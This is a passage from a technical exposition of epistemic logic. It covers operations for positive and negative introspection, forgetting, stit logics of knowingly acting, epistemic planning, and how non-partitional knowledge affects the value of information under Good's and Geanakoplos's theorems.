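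| 1 | {1, 2} | true | {1, 2} | false |
| 2 | {2, 3} | true | {2} | false |
| 3 | {3} | false | {3} | false |

Before the operation, χ is true at worlds 1 and 2, because p is true at both and world 3 is at most two steps from each. The agent at world 1 therefore knows χ and can introspect on it. It does not know that it knows χ, because at world 2 it cannot rule out world 3, so it seems to have knowledge to gain. But the operation deletes the link from 2 to 3, so world 3 is no longer reachable from 1 or 2. The agent now knows that it knows p, which makes χ false, so it no longer knows χ.

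No operation can make an agent that knows only truths know that it knows χ. If the agent knew that it knew χ, it would know that it knew p. It would also know that it knew ¬KKp, so ¬KKp would be true, contradicting the fact that it knows that it knows p. The agent can still know χ itself, whereas it cannot know a similar sentence, the Moore sentence, at all.

Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada argue that such failures do not disqualify the operation as a model of introspection. Announcing a sentence does not always make it known either, but logicians still regard the public announcement operation as a model of announcements. This is a reasonable reply to the Moorean cases, but it does not explain why the agent should know p at world 2.

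### Reflection and outside information

When χ is true at the agent's world, introspecting on χ has the same effect on the agent's knowledge as a public announcement of χ. The announcement deletes every world where χ is false. Introspection keeps those worlds but removes the links to them from χ-worlds. Neither operation removes links between χ-worlds, so the worlds reachable from the agent's world, and the links between them, are the same in both new models. Whether a sentence is true at a world depends only on that world and the worlds reachable from it, so the same sentences are true at the agent's world in both models. This is why announcing p and introspecting on p both let the agent at world 1 know that it knows p.

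A truthful announcement of χ requires χ to be true, while introspection on χ requires the agent to know χ. At world 2, someone could announce p and the agent would learn it, but the agent cannot introspect on p because it doesn't know p there. If K stands for belief instead of knowledge, the agent can also introspect on something false. For example, someone who wrongly believes that their car is in the street can reflect on that belief, but nobody can truthfully announce that the car is there.

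Surprisingly, an act of reflection has the same result as a message from outside. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada admit that their operation may seem too drastic, since it removes every possibility, however remote, that χ is false. But they say that relational models allow no alternative, because K has the same truth condition whether or not it occurs inside another K. This is right to the extent that an agent can know χ at every order only if no world where χ is false is reachable. But it does not settle which links the operation should delete, and positive inference deletes a different set.

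The deletion is easier to justify for a public announcement of p, because the agent at world 1 knows that it would have heard the same announcement at world 2. This explains why the agent would know p at world 2. Introspection brings no such message, so the same change to P(2) has no explanation.

### Introspecting on ignorance

The negative operation for χ has the precondition ¬Kχ. It adds only those links from the Euclidean closure that lead to worlds where χ is false. If the relation is reflexive, the operation makes each world where χ is false accessible from every world connected to it by a chain of links, regardless of the links' directions.

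If the operation never makes χ true where it was false, it succeeds at every order. An agent that does not know χ at w has some accessible world v where χ is false. The operation adds any missing links to v from the worlds now reachable from w. The agent therefore does not know χ at any of these worlds, so it knows at w that it does not know χ, knows that it knows this, and so on.

In the three-world example, negative introspection fails for ¬p at world 2. The negative operation for ¬p adds links to worlds 1 and 2, where ¬p is false. P(1) stays {1, 2}, while P(2) and P(3) become {1, 2, 3}, so the agent at world 2 now knows that it does not know ¬p. Unlike the Euclidean closure, this operation preserves the agent's knowledge of p at world 1.

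However, the agent at world 2 can no longer rule out world 1. Suppose that another basic statement, q, is true at 2 and 3 but false at 1. The agent at world 2 knew q before introspecting but no longer does, although q is unrelated to the question it was considering. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada give a similar example, in which introspecting on ignorance of p erases knowledge of q. In both cases the act is possible, and the agent lacks the self-knowledge that the act is meant to provide.

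Introspecting on its ignorance of ¬p also makes the agent at world 2 lose some self-knowledge. Originally it knew that it did not know p. Now it cannot rule out world 1, where it does know p, so it no longer knows that it does not know p.

Losing knowledge or belief can be a sensible response to new information. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that the door might be open. She should stop believing that it is locked, without concluding that it is open. If an agent believes a given sentence, the paper's contraction operation adds possibilities where that sentence is false; otherwise it does nothing. The operation places no conditions on the accessibility relation, so it also applies to people who are wrong about their own beliefs, such as an employer who sincerely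 professes equality but favours men in hiring. Bob's remark gives Alice a reason to reconsider, but the agent that introspects at world 2 gets no reason to doubt q, so its loss of knowledge is a defect of the introspection operation.

### One level at a time

The operations for a single proposition χ give an agent self-knowledge at every level at once. Real people may notice that they know something without noticing that they know that they know it. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada therefore define one-step operations, which raise the agent's introspection about χ by one level.

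The positive one-step operation also requires the agent to know χ. It finds the worlds where χ is false that are closest to the agent's current world, and deletes the last link on every shortest path to them. If these worlds were m steps away, any worlds where χ is false that are still reachable are now at least m + 1 steps away. If the operation preserves χ, the agent therefore gains at least one more order of knowledge of χ.

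In the three-world example, the one-step operation for p at world 1 deletes the link from 2 to 3. No other link leads from a p-world to a world where p is false, so applying the operation once gives the agent knowledge of p at every order. The one-step and single-proposition operations differ in a larger example. Add two worlds, 4 and 5, each accessible from itself, with p true at 4 and false at 5. Add links from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 5. At world 1, the one-step operation still deletes only the link from 2 to 3. The agent then knows that it knows p, but does not know that it knows that it knows p, because world 5 is three links away. Applying the operation again deletes the link from 4 to 5. The single-proposition operation deletes both links at once, and repeating it changes nothing. Crescenzi shows that repeating his positive introspection operator also changes nothing.

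The negative one-step operation finds the closest worlds where the agent knows χ and links them to the worlds in P(w) where χ is false. This can avoid the loss of q described above. The table shows the result of introspecting on ignorance of ¬p at world 2.

| Operation | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {3} |
| negative, single proposition | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
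| negative, one step | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {2, 3} |

After the one-step operation, the agent at world 2 knows that it does not know ¬p, and it still knows q. This operation never changes which plain facts the agent knows at w, because it adds links only from worlds where the agent knows χ. The agent can perform the act at w only if it does not know χ there, so no links are added from w. In this example the operation changes what the agent knows at world 3, where it knew ¬p before and no longer does. As with positive introspection, the agent gains self-knowledge at one world through a change in what it would know at another.

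The one-step operations can fail too. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada consider an agent that knows Mp, meaning it knows that p is true for all it knows. The positive operation deletes the only link from one accessible world to a world where p is true, because the agent would rule out p at the latter world. The agent then no longer knows Mp. This example is impossible for an agent that knows only truths, since such an agent cannot rule out p where p is true. But that agent still faces the Moorean failure, because the one-step operation also deletes the link from 2 to 3 in the three-world example.

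They also consider deleting the first link on each path instead of the last. For p at world 1, this removes the link from 1 to 2, as positive inference does. This version can fail even for an agent that knows only truths. Let r be a basic statement that is true only at world 2. At worlds 1 and 2, but not at world 3, r is compatible with what the agent knows, so Mr is true. The agent at world 1 therefore knows Mr but doesn't know that it knows it. If it introspects on Mr by deleting the link from 1 to 2, P(1) becomes {1}, and the agent now knows that r is false. Deleting the last link, from 2 to 3, would have let it know that it knows Mr.

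### Axioms and decidability

For the positive single-proposition operation, the basic language of epistemic logic is enough to predict what the agent will know. Write [+χ]φ for "φ is true after the links for χ have gone", whether or not the precondition was true. The main rule has two cases:

- where χ is false, [+χ]Kφ is equivalent to K[+χ]φ;
- where χ is true, [+χ]Kφ is equivalent to K(χ → [+χ]φ).

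If χ is false at a world, all links from that world remain, so φ must be true afterwards at every world that was accessible from it. If χ is true there, only links to χ-worlds remain, so φ need only be true afterwards at the accessible χ-worlds. Unlike the rule for the transitive closure, this rule involves only worlds one link away.

Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada leave the precondition, Kχ, out of the rule because it may be true at one world and false at another. At world 1 the agent knows p and can introspect on it, but at world 2, which is accessible from world 1, the agent cannot. The rule still has to describe what the agent knows at world 2 after the deletion. They add the precondition separately, by defining "the agent can introspect on χ, after which φ" as Kχ ∧ [+χ]φ.

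The negative operation requires a richer language that can follow links backwards, repeat steps and test whether χ is false. Both single-proposition operations have complete axiom systems, and their satisfiability problems are decidable, so a computer can always solve them. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada left the exact complexity for future work.

In 2019 they had no axiom system for the one-step operations. These are difficult to axiomatise because the links they delete or add depend on which world the agent is at. What the agent at w will know depends on what will be true at an accessible world v in the model changed from w. But the same operation performed at v may change different links, so a rule like the one above would describe the wrong model.

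They conjectured that the solution would need tools from hybrid logic, which can name individual worlds and so keep track of where the act took place. Logicians have since worked on hybrid logics for changing links, including Penghao Du and Qian Chen in "Axiomatization of Hybrid Logic of Link Variations", a paper in the DaLí 2023 workshop volume *Dynamic Logic* (2023). The one-step introspection operations themselves do not seem to have a published axiom system.

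### Reflecting on one's reasons

Repeating the positive one-step operation can raise an agent's introspection about a plain fact to any order. By contrast, Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a kind of reflection that works only once. The paper is about understanding why something is true, which comes in levels. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, higher levels meet stricter standards such as those of science, and ideal understanding requires every finite level.

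Each explanation in Wei's models has a grade. An agent understands why φ at level n if it knows φ and a single explanation of grade n or higher is available to it at every world it cannot rule out. If U¹ and U² stand for understanding at levels 1 and 2, the axiom about reflection is

U¹Kφ → U²Kφ.

It says that an agent that minimally understands why it knows φ also understands this at level 2. For example, suppose a child knows from her teacher that the Earth orbits the Sun. The teacher's testimony explains how she knows this. When she recognises the testimony as her reason, she better understands why she knows that the Earth orbits the Sun, but not why it does so.

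The model assigns grade 2 to every explanation that an agent obtains by reflecting on an explanation of positive grade, so repeated reflection never goes beyond level 2. The axiom does not apply to other people's knowledge or to sentences that are not about knowledge. The limit at level 2 is an assumption of the model, though it is plausible that repeated reflection on the same evidence soon stops being useful.

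The axiom is also closer to the KK principle than to an introspection operation, because it does not describe a change from level 1 to level 2. Any agent in these models that has level 1 understanding of its own knowledge already has level 2, so the models represent agents that have already reflected. Knowledge in them obeys S5, and the agent always knows which levels of understanding it has reached, so the one-step operations would add nothing to its self-knowledge. Reflection instead gives the agent a better grasp of its reasons.

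### Forgetting and knowing that one has forgotten

An agent can also learn that it is ignorant at the moment it becomes ignorant. In *Introspective forgetting*, van Ditmarsch, Herzig, Lang and colleagues (2009) model agents that forget whether certain basic statements are true and are aware that they no longer know. They contrast this with a kind of forgetting in which agents become unaware of the statements themselves, so they could no longer ask whether they are true.

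One construction shows how an agent can forget p and know that it is ignorant. It replaces each world with two copies that differ only in whether p is true. Whenever v was accessible from w, both copies of v become accessible from both copies of w. If the original relation was reflexive, every world now has access to at least one world where p is true and one where it is false. The agent therefore does not know at any world whether p is true, so it knows that it does not know, knows that it knows this, and so on.

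Sentences that do not mention p keep their truth values, because the copies differ only in whether p is true. The agent therefore keeps its knowledge of an unrelated fact q, which negative introspection on ignorance of p could erase. It does lose knowledge that connects p with other facts. If it knew q and knew that q implies p, it must forget the implication, since otherwise it could work out p again.

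An agent can know that it does not know p without knowing that it has forgotten p. Suppose the agent forgets p at world 1 of the three-world example. It then knows that it does not know p, but it cannot rule out that it started at world 2, where it never knew p, so it does not know that it has lost any knowledge. In this construction, the agent knows afterwards that it used to know p only if it knew beforehand that it knew p. If the agent at world 1 had introspected on p before forgetting it, it would know that it used to know p.

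## Can an agent be modelled as choosing to introspect?

An agent that expects to forget something might want to introspect on it first, so that it will later know that it used to know it. The introspection operations leave open whether the agent could choose to do this, because an update operation doesn't represent anyone deciding to perform it. This matters little for a public announcement, where the speaker makes the decision, but an agent that introspects by choice must decide for itself, using what it already knows.

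### Knowing that one can introspect

An agent can introspect on χ only if it knows χ (Kχ). To know that it can introspect, it must therefore already know that it knows χ (KKχ), which is what introspection is meant to give it. At world 1 of the three-world example, the agent knows p and can introspect on p, but it doesn't know that it can, because it cannot rule out world 2, where it does not know p. An agent that performs only acts it knows to be possible can therefore never use introspection to learn that it knows p.

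Negative introspection has the same problem. The act requires ¬Kχ, so unless K¬Kχ is already true, the agent does not know that the act is possible. At world 2 the agent does not know ¬p and could introspect on this ignorance, but for all it knows, it is at world 3, where it knows ¬p.

This difficulty does not arise for higher levels of positive introspection. Suppose the agent knows that it knows p, but does not know that it knows that it knows p. It then knows that it can introspect on p, and can gain the missing level by doing so. A more cautious agent might introspect only if it knows that it knows that it can. This requires KKKp, so introspecting could add only the fourth and higher orders of knowledge. An agent that required such assurance at every order could gain nothing by introspecting.

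The difficulty comes from the precondition, which other acts with similar results do not have. An announcement of p requires only that p be true. The agent at world 1 knows p, so it knows that a reliable informant could announce p. It also knows that it would then know that it knows p, since this would hold at both worlds 1 and 2. It can therefore choose to ask someone whether p, although it already knows the answer. The transitive closure has no precondition, so the agent always knows that it is possible. But at world 1 the agent can foresee that it would no longer know p afterwards.

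Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada say that introspection can take place only if its precondition holds. If the precondition were dropped here too, an agent at world 2 could come to know p by introspecting, without any evidence that distinguishes world 2 from world 3. The same would be true in partition models. Zoe, who cannot hear whether there is a dog in the yard, could introspect on the sentence "there is a dog in the yard". If there were a dog, the operation would remove her access to the world without one, and she would come to know that there was a dog just by introspecting.

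### Trying to introspect

People often try to remember something without knowing whether they will succeed, and perhaps an agent can try to introspect on p in the same way. The agent can try at every world, so it knows that it can try. The attempt succeeds at world 1, where the agent knows p, and fails at worlds 2 and 3.

If the agent notices the result, it can rule out every world where the result would have been different, so trying to introspect tests whether Kp is true. At world 1 the test succeeds, so the agent rules out world 2, and P(1) becomes {1}. The agent now knows that it knows p, but it has also learned which world it is in, as with positive inference.

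| Act | Worlds where it is possible | Does the agent at world 1 know it is possible? | P(1) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| introspecting on p | 1 | no | {1, 2} |
| introspecting on p without the precondition | 1, 2, 3 | yes | {1, 2} |
| testing whether Kp | 1, 2, 3 | yes | {1} |
| hearing an announcement of p | 1, 2 | yes | {1, 2} |
| transitive closure | 1, 2, 3 | yes | {1, 2, 3} |

In the tree model, two tests can reveal the exact height. Suppose the tree is 50 inches tall, and the observer tests whether they know that it is at least 45 inches tall. This test succeeds only if the tree is at least 50 inches tall. The observer then tests whether they know that it is at most 55 inches tall, which succeeds only if the tree is at most 50 inches tall. If the tree were instead 49 inches tall, the first test would fail, and the observer would learn that the tree is less than 50 inches tall.

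Whether this is objectionable depends on how the worlds differ. Suppose that worlds 1 and 2 differ only in whether the agent still has a reliable memory of p. Recalling p then gives the agent information about its memory, as we would expect. In the tree model, the worlds differ in the height of the tree, and noticing that it knows something about the height should not make the agent's eyesight more precise. A test of Kp is therefore a better model of recall than of reflection on inexact perception. A less accurate test, which could also succeed at world 2, would not reveal that the agent is at world 1, but it would also fail to reveal that the agent knows p.

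### Acting differently in different worlds

Theories of planning usually require an agent to choose uniformly, which means doing the same thing in any two worlds it can't tell apart. An agent can't make its act depend on a difference it can't detect. In a partition model, the agent can still act differently in different cells. Zoe can decide to put out grain only if there is a hen, but not to put out a bone only if there is a dog.

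The requirement becomes too strong if the relation is not transitive. At world 1 the agent cannot rule out world 2, so it must do the same thing at both. At world 2 it cannot rule out world 3, so it must do the same thing at those two. It therefore has to do the same thing at world 1, where it knows p, as at world 3, where it knows ¬p. In the tree model, a chain of links connects all the heights, so someone choosing a ladder would have to choose the same one for every tree, even though they can see that some trees are much taller than others. If R is reflexive, a uniform agent can act only on what it would still know if R were replaced by its Euclidean closure.

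A weaker requirement is that an agent must do the same thing whenever it has the same possibility set. The three possibility sets in the example all differ, so the agent could introspect at world 1 and wait at the other two. But if the agent knows that this is its plan and notices that it is introspecting, it can infer that it is at world 1. Carrying out the plan is therefore another test of Kp.

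*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) describes a logic in which agents can make this kind of inference. A strategy there is any function from the history of a game so far to an act, so it need not be uniform, meaning that it can prescribe different acts at positions the agent cannot tell apart. Each agent knows its own strategy and remembers whatever it has observed. Suppose an agent's strategy prescribes different acts at two such positions, and the agent can tell the acts apart. Once it has acted, only one of the two positions is consistent with its strategy and what it remembers doing, so it learns where it was when it acted. An agent can therefore act on its possibility set without learning which one it has only if it does not know its own plan or what it is doing.

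### Programs that test for knowledge

Computer scientists write programs whose instructions depend on what an agent knows. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi call them knowledge-based programs. In a typical example, a sender and a receiver are connected by an unreliable channel, and the program tells the sender to keep sending a message as long as it does not know that the receiver has got it.

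Such instructions make sense because each agent has a local state, such as a record of the messages it has sent and received. Two states of the whole system are accessible from each other for an agent exactly when its local state is the same in both, so what the agent knows depends only on its local state. To carry out an instruction of the form "if you know p, do this", the agent only needs to perform the action in the local states where it knows p.

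But sameness of local state is an equivalence relation, so the agent has both kinds of introspection from the start. An agent could follow a program instruction such as "if you know p, introspect on p", but it would never learn from doing so whether it knows p. The agent in the three-world example cannot occur in such a system. If it could not rule out world 2 when it was at world 1, it would have the same local state at both worlds and so know the same things at both.

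Externalists about knowledge would say that local states are not enough to determine what someone knows, because someone can be in the same internal state in two situations and know p in only one of them. The woman whose car was stolen can act on her memory of parking it, but her actions can't depend on whether that memory gives her knowledge. If externalists are right, nobody can strictly follow the instruction "if you know p, do this". People can at most follow a rule such as "if you seem to remember p, do this", which sometimes leads them to act when they do not know p.

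Agents can learn from each other's acts, so what they know also depends on what the program makes them do. A knowledge-based program is therefore closer to a specification than to an ordinary program. An ordinary program implements it if agents running the ordinary program act as the specification requires, given what they then know. A knowledge-based program can have exactly one implementation, several, or none.

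### Knowingly doing something

So far, choice has appeared only as a function from worlds to acts. Logics of "seeing to it that", or stit, represent it directly. They describe time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, including its future part. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories that are still possible into groups, and choosing means restricting the future to one group. Sentences are true or false at a moment on a history, which fixes both the situation and what the agent does in it. The main operators are:

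- [stit]φ: φ is true on every history in the group the agent has chosen, so its choice guarantees φ;
- ◇φ: φ is true on some history that passes through the present moment.

The formula ◇[stit]φ means that the agent has a choice that guarantees φ. In *Doing Without Action Types*, Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2020) point out that this is not enough for ability in the everyday sense. Someone picking a card from a face-down deck has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, because one of the available choices guarantees it. But they lack the epistemic ability, because they don't know which choice that is.

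John Horty and Eric Pacuit used a pair of examples to show how hard it is to express epistemic ability. In both, one agent puts a coin on a table and another bets on which side is up. The bettor can see the coin only in the first example, so only there do they have the epistemic ability to win. If φ is "the bettor wins", the formula K◇[stit]φ is true in both examples, because the bettor always knows that one of the two bets will win. The formula ◇K[stit]φ is false in both in Horty and Pacuit's models, because the bettor's knowledge in these models never includes which bet they are making. Neither formula therefore distinguishes the two examples.

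Horty and Pacuit therefore labelled choices by type, such as "betting heads", and introduced a new operator. On their account, an agent has the epistemic ability to achieve φ if it has an available type of act that it knows guarantees φ. Duijf and colleagues keep the old operators and change the accessibility relation instead. In their version, two situations are indistinguishable to an agent only if they were already indistinguishable to it and it performs the same type of act in both. The bettor who sees heads and bets heads then knows that this bet guarantees a win. ◇K[stit]φ is true in the first example and false in the second, as it should be.

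The formula K[stit]φ means that the agent knowingly does φ, a notion Jan Broersen had introduced earlier. Duijf and colleagues prove that if the original accessibility relation does not depend on what the agent is doing, their account agrees with Horty and Pacuit's for every φ that does not itself mention knowledge. They relate the two relations to the distinction in economics between ex ante knowledge, which leaves out the act the agent is performing, and ex interim knowledge, which includes it. Both kinds of knowledge obey S5 in these models, so an agent that knowingly does something also knows that it knowingly does it.

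The definitions do not require the relation to be an equivalence relation, so we can apply them to the three-world example. Suppose that at world 1 the agent can either introspect on p or wait. At worlds 2 and 3 it can only wait, because it does not know p there.

Ex ante, the agent at world 1 does not know that it can introspect. If it does introspect, then ex interim it knows that it is introspecting, which it could not be doing at world 2. This leaves only world 1, so the agent knows that it is there and that it knew p before choosing. The choice therefore gives the agent the self-knowledge that introspection was meant to provide, before any operation changes the agent's links. The agent also learns which world it is in, just as it did from the test.

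This example also creates a problem for ◇K[stit]φ as a definition of epistemic ability. Let φ be "the agent will know that it knows p". The formula ◇K[stit]φ is true at world 1, because if the agent chose to introspect, it would know that its choice guarantees φ. But K◇[stit]φ is false there, because before choosing, the agent does not know that it has a choice that guarantees φ. It therefore seems wrong to say that the agent has an epistemic ability.

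Horty and Pacuit avoid such cases by requiring an agent to have the same types of act available in all situations it cannot tell apart. Duijf and colleagues show that dropping this requirement leads to games of incomplete information, where players may not know what they are able to do. They leave open whether ◇K[stit]φ expresses epistemic ability in such games, but introspection suggests that it does not.

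We can meet the requirement by replacing introspecting with trying to introspect, which is possible at all three worlds. The agent at world 1 then cannot rule out that it is at world 2, where the attempt will fail. Like the person with the deck of cards, the agent has the causal ability to bring about φ but not the epistemic ability.

### Deciding what to believe

An agent may be able to choose a belief about its own knowledge even if it cannot choose the knowledge itself. In *A Reduction of Doxastic Logic to Action Logic*, Wansing treats every belief as the result of a choice. An agent believes a sentence if it voluntarily acquired this belief earlier and has not given it up since. The choice need not have been conscious. Because the agent acquires beliefs one at a time, it need not believe everything that follows from them, so this analysis avoids logical omniscience.

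Many philosophers deny that anyone can decide to believe something. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that if people could acquire beliefs at will, they would know they could do so whether or not the beliefs were true. But to believe something is to take it to be true, and Williams thought people could not see a state as a belief while knowing they had acquired it at will. Wansing reconstructs the argument with the premise that nobody can take something to be true and also know that they can acquire that belief voluntarily. He objects that this premise is equivalent to the conclusion, so the argument is circular.

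This objection is fair to the reconstruction, but Williams was concerned with people who know that they have acquired a belief at will, not just that they could. Someone has a reason to doubt a belief if they remember adopting it without regard to the evidence, but not merely because they could have adopted it that way. Wansing (2002), in *Seeing to it that an agent forms a belief*, claims that a consistent formal treatment of decisions to believe is possible, contrary to what Williams and others had said, but such a treatment does not show that people can make these decisions.

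The formal definition uses deliberative stit, which requires that the agent's choice guarantee a sentence and that the sentence be false on some other possible history. Let E mean that the agent is mistaken about A. Under this definition, an agent voluntarily acquires the belief that A if it deliberatively sees to it that exactly one of A and E is true. The idea is that someone who believes A is mistaken exactly when A is false. But suppose A is true, and the agent could either reject it or suspend judgement. If it suspends judgement, it isn't mistaken in the ordinary sense, so exactly one of A and E is true, and the definition implies that it has acquired the belief that A. To avoid this, "mistaken" has to include failing to believe a truth.

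On any such account, an agent could decide to believe that it knows p without knowing p. This belief would be true at world 1 and false at world 2. This avoids the precondition difficulty, but the resulting belief is no longer guaranteed to be knowledge. An agent that chooses uniformly would form the same belief at both worlds. If Williamson is right that knowledge must be reliable in similar cases, the agent's true belief at world 1 is not knowledge.

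### Proving as a choice

Inference is easier to see as a chosen act that gives knowledge. Olkhovikov and Wansing (2017), in *Inference as doxastic agency. Part II*, imagine researchers in a conference room who write proofs on a shared whiteboard, where the proofs remain forever. An agent proves A if its choice guarantees that a correct proof of A is on the board and no correct proof of A was bound to be there anyway. Proofs do not appear by themselves, so if one is on the board whatever anyone now does, someone put it there earlier.

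One operation on proofs resembles introspection. If t is a proof of A, then !t is a proof that t is a proof of A. An agent that has written t on the board can check its work and add !t. The agent can write !t without knowing that t is correct, because nothing in the model prevents agents from writing incorrect proofs, but whether the act succeeds depends on whether t is correct.

Someone who tests their own knowledge by trying to introspect is in a similar position to someone writing a proof, except that the proof-writer leaves something on the board that everyone can inspect. Olkhovikov and Wansing therefore require that once a proof's presence on the board no longer depends on anyone's choice, the community knows that it is there. It follows that if someone has proven A, the community knows that someone has proven it, and *A completeness result for implicit justification stit logic* (2017)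 uses this consequence.

K obeys S4 in this logic, so positive introspection always holds and the agent at world 1 has no counterpart in it. The logic explains how an agent can choose to produce a proof about its own proof, but it assumes that people who know something know that they know it.

### Knowing how, and planning

An agent can know that some plan would achieve its goal without knowing how to achieve it. In the logic that Yanjing Wang introduced in 2015, an agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ if a single plan works at every world where ψ is true. Each step of the plan must be possible whatever the outcome of the earlier steps.

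Let the condition ψ be p, which is true at exactly the worlds the agent cannot rule out at world 1, and let the goal be KKp. Introspecting on p is not a suitable plan, because it is impossible at world 2. At both worlds the agent can test whether Kp is true, but the test achieves the goal only at world 1. Asking a reliable informant whether p is true works at both worlds, so given p, the agent knows how to come to know that it knows p, but by asking rather than by reflecting.

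Epistemic planning is the problem of finding a sequence of acts that brings about a given state of knowledge. A computer can always solve this problem if the only acts are introspection operations and the model has finitely many worlds. The operations change only the accessibility relation, not the worlds or the basic facts, so there are finitely many possible results. With three worlds, for example, there are nine possible links and therefore 512 possible relations. The computer can work out which of these the agent can reach and check whether the goal is true in any of them.

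Planning becomes harder when acts can also copy worlds, as the forgetting operation does, because the models can then grow without limit and a search may never end. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that the problem is still decidable for a single agent that satisfies S5. Such an agent's knowledge depends only on which combinations of basic facts it cannot rule out, so the extra copies make no difference. With a fixed, finite number of basic statements, the agent can therefore be in only finitely many situations that differ in facts or knowledge.

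In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), Guillaume Aucher and Bolander proved that the general problem is undecidable for two agents that satisfy S5, and even for one agent that satisfies only S4. This holds even if the acts change only what agents know, not the basic facts. An S4 agent can be uncertain about its own ignorance, and the resulting patterns of uncertainty can be arbitrarily complex even with only a few basic statements. So negative introspection makes planning easier for one agent, just as it makes satisfiability easier.

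A similar contrast holds between particular link changes and arbitrary ones. Satisfiability is decidable for formulas about what is true after the agent introspects on χ, because the operation for χ fixes which links to delete or add. One could instead ask whether deleting some link would make a given sentence true. Van Benthem introduced sabotage logic, which can express such questions, to describe a traveller who moves through a network while an opponent removes connections. On a given finite model, a computer can try each deletion. But satisfiability for sabotage logic is undecidable, even with a single accessibility relation, as it is for related logics that add or reverse arbitrary links. Hans van Ditmarsch, Wiebe van der Hoek and Louwe Kuijer proved in 2017 that satisfiability is also undecidable for arbitrary arrow update logic, which can express that some way of selectively deleting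 links would make a sentence true.

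## Does introspection improve an agent's decisions?

An agent might want to introspect to make better decisions. To measure this benefit, decision theorists compare the agent's expected payoff when it acts on its information with its expected payoff when it ignores that information. Free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent with full introspection, but it can make an agent without full introspection worse off. In that case, introspection might remove the loss.

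### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never does worse, in expectation, by collecting free evidence before it decides. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) names an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners of this result.

Let π(w) be the prior probability of world w, and u(a, w) the utility of act a at w. At each world w, the agent chooses an act a that maximises

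Σ π(v)u(a, v), summed over all v in P(w).

Suppose the model is a partition model, and let b be the act the agent would choose with no information.

1. Within each cell, the agent chooses the same act at every world. Summed over the cell, this act does at least as well as b.
2. Every world belongs to exactly one cell. Adding up the sums for all the cells therefore gives the expected utility of acting on the information, and the same addition for b gives the expected utility of b.
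3. So acting on the information is at least as good as choosing b.

Step 2 of Good's proof relies on an assumption he did not state. Dorst points out in *Evidence* that the proof requires accessibility to be an equivalence relation. If possibility sets overlap without being identical, the addition counts some worlds more than once.

### A losing bet

Suppose the worlds in the three-world example are equally likely, and someone offers the agent a bet that loses 1 at world 1, wins 2 at world 2 and loses 3 at world 3. With no information, the agent expects to lose 2/3 by betting, so it declines and gets 0.

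Now suppose the agent has its usual possibility sets.

- At world 1 it cannot rule out world 2. The bet's average payoff over these two worlds is +1/2, so it accepts, and loses 1.
- At world 2 it cannot rule out world 3. The average payoff is −1/2, so it declines.
- At world 3 it knows that it would lose, so it declines.

The agent bets only at world 1. The bet looks good there because of what it would win at world 2, but the agent never bets at world 2. Its expected payoff is therefore −1/3, and it would have done better not to learn anything.

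This agent takes its information at face value. If it knew that it bets only at world 1, it could infer from accepting the bet that it was about to lose. But if it then resolved never to bet, it would learn nothing from declining, and at world 1 the bet would look good again.

### Geanakoplos's theorem

A partition is sufficient for free information to be harmless, but it is not necessary. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper he first circulated in 1989, identifies three conditions:

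- Truthfulness: the relation is reflexive.
- Knowing what one knows: the relation is transitive.
- Nesting: any two possibility sets are either disjoint or such that one contains the other.

Suppose P satisfies all three, and Q is a partition coarser than P, meaning that P(w) is a subset of Q(w) for every w. Then, by the theorem, an agent acting on P has at least as high an expected utility as an agent acting on Q, whatever the acts, utilities and prior probabilities. Conversely, if P violates any of the conditions, there is a coarser partition Q and a decision problem in which the agent acting on P does strictly worse.

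We can see why the conditions suffice by comparing P with no information. At worlds where the agent can rule out nothing, it acts as it would without information. Let S be the largest possibility set among the other worlds. By transitivity, worlds in S have access only to worlds in S, and by truthfulness and nesting, the remaining worlds outside S have access to none of the worlds in S. The decision problem therefore splits into two smaller ones, and the same argument applies to each.

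The three-world example violates both transitivity and nesting, since {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap and neither contains the other. But positive introspection alone does not guarantee nesting. Geanakoplos describes a person who remembers good news and forgets bad news. Suppose this person receives two reports, at least one of them good. If both are good, the person remembers both. If only one is good, they remember that one and cannot rule out that the other was good too. Their accessibility relation is reflexive and transitive, but the possibility sets for the two cases with one good report overlap without nesting.

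One of Geanakoplos's numerical examples fits this case. The probability that both reports are good is 3/7, and each mixed case has probability 2/7. A bet wins 1 if both reports are good and loses 1 otherwise. After one good report, the person thinks it 3/5 likely that both were good, and accepts the bet. They also accept when both are good, so they always bet and lose 1/7 on average. The transitive closure and positive inference would not help, because both leave this relation unchanged.

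Geanakoplos interprets nesting as a fixed order in memory, so that anyone who remembers a report also remembers every earlier one. The person above remembers only the first report in one mixed case and only the second in the other.

Negative introspection is not necessary. Bob knows which state he is in when it is state 1 but cannot tell when it is state 2, and he still satisfies all three conditions. If the states are equally likely and a bet wins 1 in state 1 and loses 2 in state 2, Bob bets only in state 1 and expects to gain 1/2. According to Geanakoplos, the three conditions are also necessary and sufficient to prevent agents from speculating against each other in equilibrium.

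The theorem compares P only with partitions. When neither of two models is a partition, the agent with more information can do worse, even if both models satisfy the conditions. Suppose the bet pays −2, +3 and −2 at worlds 1, 2 and 3, which are equally likely. An agent whose possibility sets at these worlds are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} and {3} bets only at world 2 and has an expected payoff of 1. An agent with the smaller sets {1, 2}, {2} and {3} also bets at world 1 and has an expected payoff of only 1/3.

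### What introspection does to the bet

The table returns to the original bet, with payoffs −1, +2 and −3, and shows how the agent does after each operation.

| Agent's information | Worlds where it bets | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
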